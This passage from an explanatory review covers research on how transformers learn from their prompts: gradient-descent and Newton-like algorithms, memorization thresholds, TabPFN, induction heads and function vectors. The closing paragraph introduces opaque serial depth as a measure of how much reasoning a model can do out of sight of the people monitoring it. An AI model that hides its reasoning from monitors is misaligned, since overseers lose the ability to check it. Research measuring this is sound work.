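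A second step has to correct the error left by the first, so the layer also replaces each label with the part that the current coefficient doesn't explain, $y_i - w_1 x_i$. The next layer computes the same sum with these remainders and adds the result to the running prediction, so the network never has to represent $w$ explicitly.

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the true coefficient is 2. For a new input of 3, the right answer is 6. The first layer computes $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 2 \times 3) = 3$, and later layers move the prediction toward 6.

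| Layers so far | Remaining labels | Implied coefficient | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The error in the coefficient halves at each layer because every step multiplies it by $1 - \eta \sum_i x_i^2$, which here is $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples and ten coefficients, and its weights came out essentially the same as the ones constructed by hand. The match was visible by eye after a correction for scale, which the design leaves arbitrary. A network with weights halfway between the trained and the constructed ones had the same loss as either. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse together. When the researchers applied the trained layer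 50 times in a row, with its updates scaled down to 75%, the loss kept falling, although the layer had been applied only once per prompt in training.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2024) proves that, on a standard version of the regression task, no setting of the weights in a single layer of this kind does better than one gradient step. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training from a suitable random start reaches the best possible loss, though the trained layer can fail when the inputs come from a different distribution than in training. This is a rare case where theorists can say both what the best algorithm is and that training finds it. The one-step limit comes from the network having only one linear layer, and adding a second layer removes it.

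### Faster than gradient descent

With several layers, the trained networks beat the same number of plain gradient steps. Plain gradient descent has to use one step size for every direction in the data. If the inputs vary a lot in one direction and little in another, a step that is safe for the first is too timid for the second. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained layers also reshape the inputs, replacing each $x$ with

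$$(I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and training sets the number $\gamma$. This shrinks the directions with the most variation. If the squared inputs add up to 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and $\gamma$ is 0.1, one such layer changes the totals to 1.44 and 0.81, so their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. They called the combined method GD++. With constants tuned for each layer, its predictions matched those of a trained five-layer network almost perfectly.

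Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that a different and much faster method describes trained transformers better. In the example above, the least-squares answer is $\sum x_i y_i$ divided by $S = \sum x_i^2$, or 10/5. The iterative Newton method finds $1/S$ without dividing, by repeatedly improving a guess $M$:

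$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k .$$

From a first guess of 0.1, $M$ goes to 0.15 and then 0.1875, so the coefficient $10M$ goes from 1.0 to 1.5 to 1.875. Each step squares the relative error, $1 - MS$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.0625 and is 0.000015 after four steps. Newton's method needs four steps to get the error below a thousandth, and gradient descent from zero needs ten. Gradient descent takes sixteen steps to reach the same error that Newton's method reaches in four.

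The gap between gradient descent and Newton's method is larger when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the variation in the most variable direction to that in the least variable, and let $\epsilon$ be the acceptable error. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$, while Newton's method needs about $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$.

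Fu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with softmax attention, then fitted a separate output layer to each of its internal layers to measure how accurate the prediction was at that depth. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, and some single layers made as much as hundreds of gradient steps. Uneven data barely slowed the transformer, which fits Newton's method and rules out plain gradient descent. The last layers improved more slowly, perhaps because the error was already so small that reducing it further would barely lower the training loss.

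They also proved that a transformer can perform one Newton step per layer, plus a few extra layers for preparation. An earlier construction in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* needed 13 layers per step. The trained network apparently performs three steps per layer, so it is faster than both hand-built versions.

The dispute between gradient descent and Newton's method later came to matter much less. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proved that GD++, a variant of gradient descent, needs only about $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps with the right constants, as Newton's method does. By repeatedly transforming the inputs, GD++ in effect inverts the data matrix step by step. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the constructions to logistic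 regression, where the labels are binary and no formula gives the solution directly.

### How the algorithm changes with depth, width and noise

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2023) tests how the learning algorithm a transformer acquires changes with model size. The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on regression problems with eight coefficients and compared their predictions with those of several textbook methods. A one-layer transformer behaved most like a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was poor. Transformers with two to four layers behaved like ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and those with eight or more behaved like least squares without the penalty. Widening the network produced a similar progression on problems with 16 coefficients.

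When the training data had noisy labels, the best possible predictor was ridge regression with a penalty equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients. At every noise level that Akyürek and colleagues tried, their large transformer matched ridge regression most closely at that penalty.

Larger networks therefore found better algorithms until they reached least squares and ridge regression, which are optimal on these linear regression tasks. Because the tasks set this limit, the plateau is not evidence that a transformer's learning algorithms stop improving on tasks where the best method is out of reach.

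Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on regression problems in which each prompt had its own noise level, which the network had to estimate along with the coefficients. GD++ failed on this task, treating every prompt as equally noisy. The trained transformers did better, matching or beating several baselines built from exact ridge regression.

With $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the ideal answer is roughly the least-squares answer multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$, so with 20 examples and a variance of 5, the least-squares answer should shrink by a fifth. Noise makes the labels larger on average, and the trained layers scale the labels down by an amount that depends on the sum of their squares, so they shrink the answer more when there is more noise. They also use something like momentum, carrying over part of each update to the next. Vladymyrov and colleagues describe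 the combination as a new algorithm. A version of the network with only four effective parameters per layer performed about as well as the full one.

The same paper proves that however many layers a linear transformer has, its output for a new input is always a linear function of that input, with coefficients that depend on the examples, so it cannot learn to square a number. A standard transformer does not have this limit because every layer also contains a small neural network that transforms each position separately. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that with this addition, an attention layer can fit sine waves by performing its gradient step on the transformed inputs.

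### Telling one algorithm from another

Two procedures can agree on every answer and still work differently. In the example above, gradient descent, Newton's method and the exact formula all end up at 2, so a prediction of 6 for an input of 3 doesn't show which one was used. Akyürek and colleagues therefore presented most of their results as agreement between predictions, regardless of the algorithm that produced them.

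To get closer to the mechanism, Fu and colleagues compared intermediate answers layer by layer, though their method has to train a new output layer at each depth. Akyürek and colleagues instead trained small "probe" networks to read quantities out of a transformer's internal state. The sum $\sum_i x_i y_i$, which both gradient descent and the exact formula need, became readable around layer 7 of 16, and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12. One would expect this order if the network computes the coefficients from the sum. But a probe only shows that the information is present, and the coefficients were encoded in a more complicated way than in any of the constructions.

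Comparing the weights directly is the most convincing test, but it works only for the simplest networks. For five-layer networks with different weights in each layer, von Oswald and colleagues could not average the trained and constructed weights without raising the loss, even though the two networks' predictions agreed almost perfectly.

Descriptions of two different algorithms sometimes fit the same computation, and then there is no fact about which one the network uses. One step of gradient descent from zero weights predicts by adding up the examples' labels, each multiplied by its example's similarity to the new input. This can equally be described as a form of kernel regression, which doesn't involve descending a loss. So "transformers learn by gradient descent" is a stronger claim about a network that takes many steps than about one that takes a single step.

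### Closer to language models

Unlike language models, most of these networks use linear attention and predict numbers, and many receive each input already paired with its label.

*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) addressed two of these differences by training softmax attention to sort points on a sphere into classes whose boundaries changed with every prompt. The paper proved that one softmax layer can perform a gradient step in which nearby examples count for much more than distant ones. The step size also adapts to the prompt and is smaller when many examples lie close to the new point. Trained softmax layers behaved much like this construction and did better than linear ones on the harder versions of the task.

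The network can learn to pair inputs with labels itself. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and labels in separate positions, a trained two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer had apparently learned to join each input to the label after it by copying.

*Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald et al., 2023) trained a network only to predict the next element of a sequence. Each sequence had its own hidden rule that produced each element from the one before, with some noise. Nothing was marked as an example or a label. The early layers of the trained network joined neighbouring elements into pairs, and the later layers improved a guess at the rule in a way that resembled gradient descent. The same network could then learn from ordinary regression examples without further training. This partly answers the objection that such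 experiments explicitly train a model to learn from examples. However, the sequences were all of one simple kind, and the only way to predict them well was to work out the hidden rule, which is true of very little text.

### Memorizing the tasks or learning the method

A network trained on a fixed set of tasks can memorize them. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model predicts that the network will learn a general method instead once the tasks are varied enough, and experiments with regression tasks can measure how many tasks that takes.

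Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, trained transformers on regression with eight coefficients, noisy labels and a fixed collection of coefficient lists $w_1, \dots, w_M$. The best predictor for that collection is a weighted average of the lists,

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_m e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_m = \sum_i (y_i - w_m \cdot x_i)^2 ,$$

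in which a list counts for less the worse it fits the examples. This predictor can only choose among lists it knows. Ridge regression makes no use of the collection, so it is slightly worse on the training tasks and far better on new ones.

With few lists, the transformers behaved like the weighted average and failed on new coefficients. Above a threshold of very roughly 16,000 to 33,000 lists, they behaved like ridge regression and solved new problems about as well as any method can. Garg and colleagues had found that 1,000 to 10,000 distinct functions were enough to do well on new ones in a different setup, so the number needed depends on the details of the experiment.

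The networks above the threshold generalized because they were not Bayes-optimal for their training data, on which the weighted average would have had a lower loss. This complicates the idea that training pushes a model towards the ideal predictor for its training distribution and that this predictor sets the upper limit. The ideal predictor for a finite collection of text would have memorized the collection, and the interesting learning happens before a model reaches that point.

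Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation of why networks stop short. They treat training as a contest between a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, in which a predictor gains from low loss and pays for complexity. Leaving out the exponents in their fitted formula, memorizing wins when

$$N\,\Delta L > \Delta K ,$$

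where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is, and $\Delta K$ is how much more complex it is. Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor longer, which raises $\Delta K$. It also reduces $\Delta L$, because a dense enough collection contains something close to any new task, and the general method has little left to lose by ignoring it. The amount of training needed before memorizing wins is $\Delta K/\Delta L$, so it should grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that it did. Their formula predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training almost perfectly, in regression and in two other kinds of task, without any access to the weights.

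A network can therefore learn a general method and later lose it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their network had to label images of handwritten characters. It could copy the label from a similar character earlier in the prompt, or memorize the label each character always had in training. To tell which it was doing, they tested it with randomly reassigned labels, which it could predict only by using the prompt. Learning from the prompt appeared early, then faded as training continued and memorization replaced it. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss curve showed no sign of the change. A penalty on large weights helped preserve the ability to learn from the prompt.

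Raventós and colleagues did not find that networks above their threshold returned to memorization when given more training data. According to Wurgaft and colleagues' account, the networks would eventually do so, and the two results may differ only in how long the networks were trained.

Language models are probably on the safe side of this trade-off. Human text contains far more tasks than these experiments did, most of those tasks appear in many variations, and developers have traditionally trained on the text only once or a few times. Repeating it many times raises the risk because it increases $N$ without adding tasks.

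### Functions that small transformers fail to learn

In regression, even a rough answer predicts fairly well. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) instead tested transformers on rules with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs by Learning to Learn Discrete Functions*. On simple families of rules, such as conjunctions ("yes if the third and seventh bits are 1 and the ninth is 0"), trained transformers came close to the best known learning algorithm. They did worse on more complex formulas, and no better than guessing on the parity of a hidden set of bits.

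The parity result is the clearest failure in this literature, because Gaussian elimination solves the same problems easily. It is consistent with what Kim and Suzuki, and separately Hahn and Rofin, proved about parity. But it doesn't show that a transformer would fail if it were given intermediate steps or had already learned elimination from textbooks.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also gave some transformers prompts that began with a teaching sequence, a short set of examples chosen so that only one possible rule fits them. These transformers learned two algorithms for the same task and used whichever suited the prompt. One worked out the rule from the few examples in a teaching sequence, and the other, for prompts with random examples, needed more of them. Attention wasn't essential to most of these results, since some designs without it did almost as well.

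On similar rules, language models available in 2023, including GPT-4, did about as well as nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the answer from the most similar example. The models must have learned from the prompt, because the rules were random and could not have been in the training text. But their learning was much cruder than that of a small transformer trained only on such rules.

### Training on the output of random programs

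If more varied tasks produce more general learners, the natural extreme is to train on everything a computer can generate. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) did a finite version of this by running random programs on a universal Turing machine and training networks to predict their output symbol by symbol. Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal one for such data.

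There are infinitely many programs, some never halt, and some never stop printing, so Grau-Moya and colleagues capped program length at $L$, running time at $s$ steps and output at $n$ symbols. They proved that the best predictor for the capped data approaches Solomonoff's as all three limits and the number of samples grow. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers also proved that sampling can favour promising programs without losing universality, as long as every program keeps some chance of being sampled. Favouring promising programs raised the yield of interesting ones 137-fold in the small programming language they used.

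According to the proofs, a network that fits the data perfectly would be a universal learner. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions behind this unrealistic, because the network must have the capacity to represent the ideal predictor and the training method must find it. No transformer with a fixed number of layers has that capacity.

In these experiments, larger models predicted better. Large transformers trained on program outputs also did well on other tasks, which suggests that they had learned reusable methods and not just the quirks of one programming language. On simpler data, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, the large networks matched context tree weighting, the optimal predictor for such data. Even these networks are small by the standards of language models, so the improvement with size is encouraging, but we don't know how far it continues.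 The results do show that a model can learn a very wide range of tasks without relying on separate tricks for each.

### A learned method against tuned conventional ones

The experiments so far compare transformers with methods that are optimal or nearly so, so the transformers can't win by much. But nobody knows the best way to learn from real tables of data, such as hospital records or house prices. Decades of competition have produced very good methods for these, most of them based on decision trees.

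*Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer that learns from such tables in its context. It has 12 layers and roughly 7 million weights, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's. It trained on about 130 million artificial tables and no real ones. To make each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, generates data from it, and picks some of the quantities as columns and one as the label. TabPFN receives a table's labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in a forward pass, without training on that table.

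The comparison covered 29 classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows. Scores ran from 0 for the worst method on each dataset to 1 for the best. Untuned TabPFN averaged 0.939, while CatBoost, a leading tree-based method, averaged 0.752 untuned and 0.822 after four hours of tuning. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and beat an ensemble of the strongest conventional methods given four hours, about 5,000 times as long.

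These figures come from TabPFN's developers and apply to small tables with at most 500 columns. The size of table that TabPFN can handle has grown quickly. The first version, from 2022, handled about 1,000 rows. TabPFN-2.5, which the developers' company released in late 2025, is meant for 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The company reports that, on a public benchmark, it matches a conventional ensemble tuned for four hours. Its designers changed the architecture and the artificial data as well as the scale, so this growth doesn't show the effect of scale alone.

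TabPFN is strong evidence that gradient descent can produce a learning algorithm better than the ones people designed for the same task, so human ingenuity is not an upper limit. A short computation also seems to be less of a handicap than one might expect. Tree-boosting methods build hundreds of trees one after another, each correcting the last, while TabPFN gets better answers with 12 layers.

TabPFN is weaker evidence about language models because its training data was unlike ordinary text. Each of its 130 million training examples was a learning problem, and its developers designed the mix to resemble the problems it would later face. A language model has far more weights than it would need to hold a procedure like TabPFN's, so its size is not the obstacle. But it has to acquire its learning algorithms from text in which most tokens train other abilities, and all of those algorithms have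 to share its layers.

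## What inspection of trained language models has found

To find a language model's learning algorithms, researchers record what each part of the network does while it processes a prompt. They then disable or replace parts and measure how the predictions change. They need these experiments because nobody can identify the algorithms just by reading the model's billions of weights. TabPFN's developers, by contrast, already knew what kind of learner they were training.

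Researchers study attention heads most, because information from the examples in a prompt can reach the answer only through attention. They can ablate a head, which means removing its contribution. They usually do this by replacing its output with its average over many prompts, because an output of zero may disrupt later layers simply by being unusual. They can also patch a head, which means giving it the output it had on a different prompt.

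These experiments show cause and effect, which a probe can't do, but only on the prompts tested. Ablation can also miss a head's role when another head does the same job, because removing either one alone may change nothing.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-understood mechanism for learning from a prompt. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", with each word a single token, and the model has just reached another "Mrs". At the first mention, a head in an early layer copied information about "Mrs" into the position of "Dursley". At the second "Mrs", the query of a head in a later layer, called the induction head, matches positions that hold information about a preceding "Mrs". The induction head therefore receives information from the position of "Dursley" and raises the probability of "Dursley" as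 the next token.

Induction heads implement a crude learning algorithm, because their predictions improve as the context supplies more precedents. The algorithm also causes errors. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models that had just formed induction heads became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

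Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion weights. They measured learning from context by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically assigns the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models had neither the jump nor induction heads, because an induction head depends on an earlier layer.

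To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture so that each position's key could also include information about the previous token, which lets a single layer form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models made the jump, and two-layer models made it sooner than before. In small models made only of attention layers, ablating the induction heads removed almost all learning from context. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models and only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, so another mechanism may have formed at the same time and contributed to this learning.

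Some induction heads in the 13-billion-weight model could do more than copy. One was given a sentence in English, French and German, and attended to the word whose meaning should come next. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, even though the words were different. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads apply the same matching and copying to more abstract representations. If so, the learning algorithm could become more powerful as the model's concepts improve, even if its basic steps stay the same.

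After the jump, the difference in loss between the two positions stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one. This doesn't show that the learning algorithm stopped improving, because large models predicted better than small ones at every position. They gained most of this advantage within the first ten tokens. From there, they improved by as much as small models did, but from a lower loss, where improvement is probably harder.

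### Vectors that represent a task

An induction head that only copies can't respond to "hot" with "cold" unless "cold" has already appeared in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that signal which task the rest of the network should perform. They studied models with 6 to 70 billion weights on more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, countries' capitals and French translations.

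For each task $t$, they averaged every head's output over many prompts with correct examples, which gives $\bar a^t$. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task. With this spoiled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

$$f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

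Researchers selected the ten attention heads with the largest effect across tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 448 heads. For each task, they summed those heads' average outputs to get a function vector. Adding this vector about a third of the way up the network raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model got right when given ten examples.

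The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J almost never continued with an antonym, but adding the antonym vector raised the rate to 55%. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing with a different method. They divided the forward pass into a learning stage, which turns the examples into a vector, and an application stage, which uses the vector to answer the question. They extracted the vector using a dummy question, so that it wouldn't depend on the real one. They then ran the model on the real question with the vector inserted and no examples. In models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this kept about 80% to 90%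 of the accuracy that examples gave, compared with 10% to 20% when the model had neither the vector nor examples. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

These results fit task recognition well. A prompt that lists a few other countries and their capitals doesn't contain the capital of France, so the vector can only direct the model to knowledge it already has. But a vector can hold more than the name of a task. Pythia-12B, an open model, represents each token with 5,120 numbers, which could easily encode the 20 coefficients of a regression problem. Hendel and colleagues don't explain how the network forms or uses the vector, and their tasks all had one-token answers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures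 that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

A single fixed vector doesn't work for harder tasks. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, explain why by separating out what the examples do to an attention head. The head's output $u$ is an average of information from all positions, with weights that add up to 1. Let $w$ be the share of the weight that falls outside the examples, $u'$ the output the head would have if its attention skipped the examples, and $b$ the contribution of the examples. Then

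$$u = w\,u' + b.$$

For instance, if 30% of a head's attention goes to the examples, information from them replaces 30% of what the head would otherwise have passed on. A function vector includes something like $b$ but leaves out $w$, which scales information about the current question. Xiong and colleagues averaged both quantities over a set of prompts and used them to adjust the attention heads on new questions without examples. In tests on four models with 3 to 8 billion weights and eight tasks, including mathematics problems, this recovered more of the benefit of examples overall than earlier methods that used fixed vectors. Only a few layers and positions mattered, but they differed from task to task, so a search in one fixed place would miss some of them.

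### Which heads matter in larger models

Induction heads and function vectors are rival explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every attention head on both mechanisms and took the top 2% for each. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the heads in each group also scored fairly high on the other mechanism, so removing one group could damage both mechanisms.

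To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while keeping the top heads of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

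This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues because the two papers measured different things. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads shrank the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more, while removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more on tasks with examples. A model can therefore have several mechanisms for learning from context, and the measure affects which one looks most important.

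Training records suggest that induction heads help function-vector heads form. In the Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end. Many of them had started as induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone, which would make the more complex function-vector mechanism easier for gradient descent to reach. They also consider the possibility that some heads do both jobs.

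### Whether language models run gradient descent

Small transformers trained on regression can learn from their prompts by something close to gradient descent. In 2022, Dai and colleagues argued that large language models do too. Their argument starts from what fine-tuning, or further training on examples, does to a layer's weight matrix. Gradient descent adds a term for each example, made from the example's input $x_i$ and an error signal $e_i$. For a new input $x$, the total change $\Delta W$ adds

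$$\Delta W x = \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

to the layer's output. This has the same form as the sum that linear attention computes in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, so examples in a prompt can act like a temporary change to the weights. Dai and colleagues also compared GPT models that had examples in the prompt with models fine-tuned on the same examples, and reported that the two methods changed predictions and attention in similar ways.

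Describing the effect of examples as a change to a layer's weights doesn't show that a model performs gradient descent. Xiong and colleagues' formula also describes the effect this way, and it is exact for standard attention, but it holds for every pattern of attention, including that of a network with random weights that has learned nothing. One would also have to show that the change follows the gradient of some loss.

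According to Zhou and colleagues, later work cast doubt on the comparison with fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues found problems with its measures and baselines, and after addressing them found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of learning. They also found that information flows differently in the two. When a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on all the layers above it, because it depends on the error at the output.

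In 2023, Shen and colleagues objected that the theory's hand-built weights had properties that real models' weights lack. They also tested how the order of the examples affects the results. A gradient step on all the examples at once adds up their contributions, so order makes no difference, but language models often answer differently when the same examples are reordered. Gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order, but Zhou and colleagues report that its sensitivity to order also differed from that of learning in the prompt.

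The evidence now suggests that language models don't generally learn from prompts by ordinary gradient descent on the examples. Their methods aren't necessarily cruder. Fu and colleagues' small transformers departed from gradient descent because they had learned a faster method.

### Neither memory nor a clean algorithm

If a model has learned a general rule for copying, it should copy any tokens equally well. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and on several LLaMA models. Four of their six tasks used random tokens, so the models could not have memorized the answers. In the simplest task, the model sees a random sequence, a random gap, and then the start of the same sequence, which it has to continue.

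Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights scored between 93% and 100% on this task when the tokens were common words, which rules out pure memorization. But accuracy fell with rarer tokens. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tokens shrank early in training, stabilized after about 20,000 steps, and was about the same at every model size.

Accuracy dropped sharply on slightly harder tasks. When ten random tokens, different each time, interrupted the repeated pattern, Pythia-12B's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, each example listed four words and then repeated the one in a certain position. Pythia-12B scored 90.1% when the position was the last and 77.8% when it was the first, but only 22.4% for the second and 29.7% for the third, where picking one of the four words at random would give 25%.

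Niu and colleagues conclude that learning from context is neither memorization nor a full symbolic algorithm (a rule that applies regardless of the symbols). They think scaling is unlikely to remove this learning's dependence on token statistics, and they conjecture that there is a theoretical upper bound on the general ability a model can gain by learning from context alone.

Their experiments support the first conclusion better than the conjecture. A model could have a perfectly general copying rule and still fail on rare tokens, because training has given it poorer representations of them and its queries and keys match less reliably. The fault would then be in the algorithm's inputs. The results also don't show that other models would have the same weaknesses. On the interrupted patterns where Pythia-12B scored 70.7%, a LLaMA model with about 3 billion weights scored 93.7%. Within the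 Pythia series, the 2.8-billion-weight model did better than the 12-billion-weight one. Training data and design evidently matter a great deal, so a plateau in one series of models is weak evidence about language models in general.

Two of the tasks also required knowledge from training. The Pythia models improved steadily with size on word translation and kept improving late in training. Their performance fluctuated on questions about what would follow if two countries swapped capitals.

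Niu and colleagues also split Pythia-12B's final internal state into 5,120 independent directions and counted how many, taken alone, favoured the right answer by more than a set amount. On all six tasks, this number rose until about training step 20,000 and then gradually declined, even though accuracy changed very differently across tasks. This suggests that some internal development is shared across tasks, but it doesn't show what the model computes.

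### Planned steps and piecemeal rules

More detailed methods trace how a model gets from a particular prompt to its answer. In 2025, Anthropic applied one of these, circuit tracing, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size. The researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from millions of "features" that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They traced which features activated which others, then checked the result by changing the same concepts in the original model.

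When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for a possible rhyme word were active before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed those features, it ended the line with a different word. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer became Sacramento. Claude therefore did some planning and multi-step inference within its forward passes. But their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations were incomplete.

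In other work, Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in several models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and found collections of narrow rules but no general procedure for addition. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a number or a result falling within a certain range, and the models combined many of these partial clues to produce the answer. Claude added in a similar way, with one pathway estimating the sum and another working out its last digit.

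Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its force predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has found the simplest general explanation of its data.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Carrying digits from right to left takes sequential steps, which use up layers, while a network can apply many narrow rules at once. A model may well combine narrow rules into steps and use those in a plan. None of these three studies shows what a model does when it has to learn an unfamiliar rule from its prompt.

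### Following one mechanism across model sizes

Several studies applied the same test to models of different sizes, which is the comparison that bears most directly on an upper limit.

| Study | Range of model sizes | What happened as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 13 million to 13 billion (main series) | Induction heads formed at every size; the difference in loss between early and late tokens stayed about the same |
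| Todd and colleagues | 6 billion to 70 billion | Function vectors worked at every size, and best in the largest model |
| Hendel and colleagues | 2.8 billion to 30 billion | Task vectors kept a similar share of accuracy |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 70 million to 7 billion | Function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy |
| Niu and colleagues | 14 million to 12 billion | The gap between common and rare tokens persisted; translation improved |

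Yin and Steinhardt come closest to tracking how a mechanism changes as models grow, because they removed the same kinds of head at every size. They found that larger models depend more on function-vector heads, but they did not show that those heads compute anything more sophisticated. The heads' scores showed no clear trend with size and were highest in two mid-sized Pythia models. None of these studies worked out the full algorithm at one model size and then measured how it changed at the next size.

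These studies could also easily have missed a sophisticated algorithm. The method for finding function vectors averages a head's output over many prompts, which keeps what the prompts have in common and removes the rest. If a model solved regression problems in its prompt by working out the coefficients, and each prompt had different coefficients, they would largely cancel out in the average, and the heads that carried them would get low scores.

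Most of the tasks also have simple rules and one-word answers, so a model can solve them without a more elaborate procedure, even if it has one. An algorithm spread over many heads, some of which can replace others, could still work after researchers remove any few of them. If a model does part of its learning in a chain of thought, researchers who inspect a single forward pass will see only one step of it.

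## How much a model can work out in one forward pass

A learning algorithm that runs inside one forward pass must finish before the model produces its next token, so how complex it can be depends partly on how many operations the pass can perform in sequence. The circuit proofs show how this limit behaves as prompts grow indefinitely. For real models, researchers can count the operations.

### Counting the steps

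*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations, each needing the result of the one before, that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know how much reasoning a model could do out of sight of the people monitoring it. Opaque serial depth also measures how much sequential computation a model has for learning between one written token and the next. In an ordinary transformer every written token is readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass.

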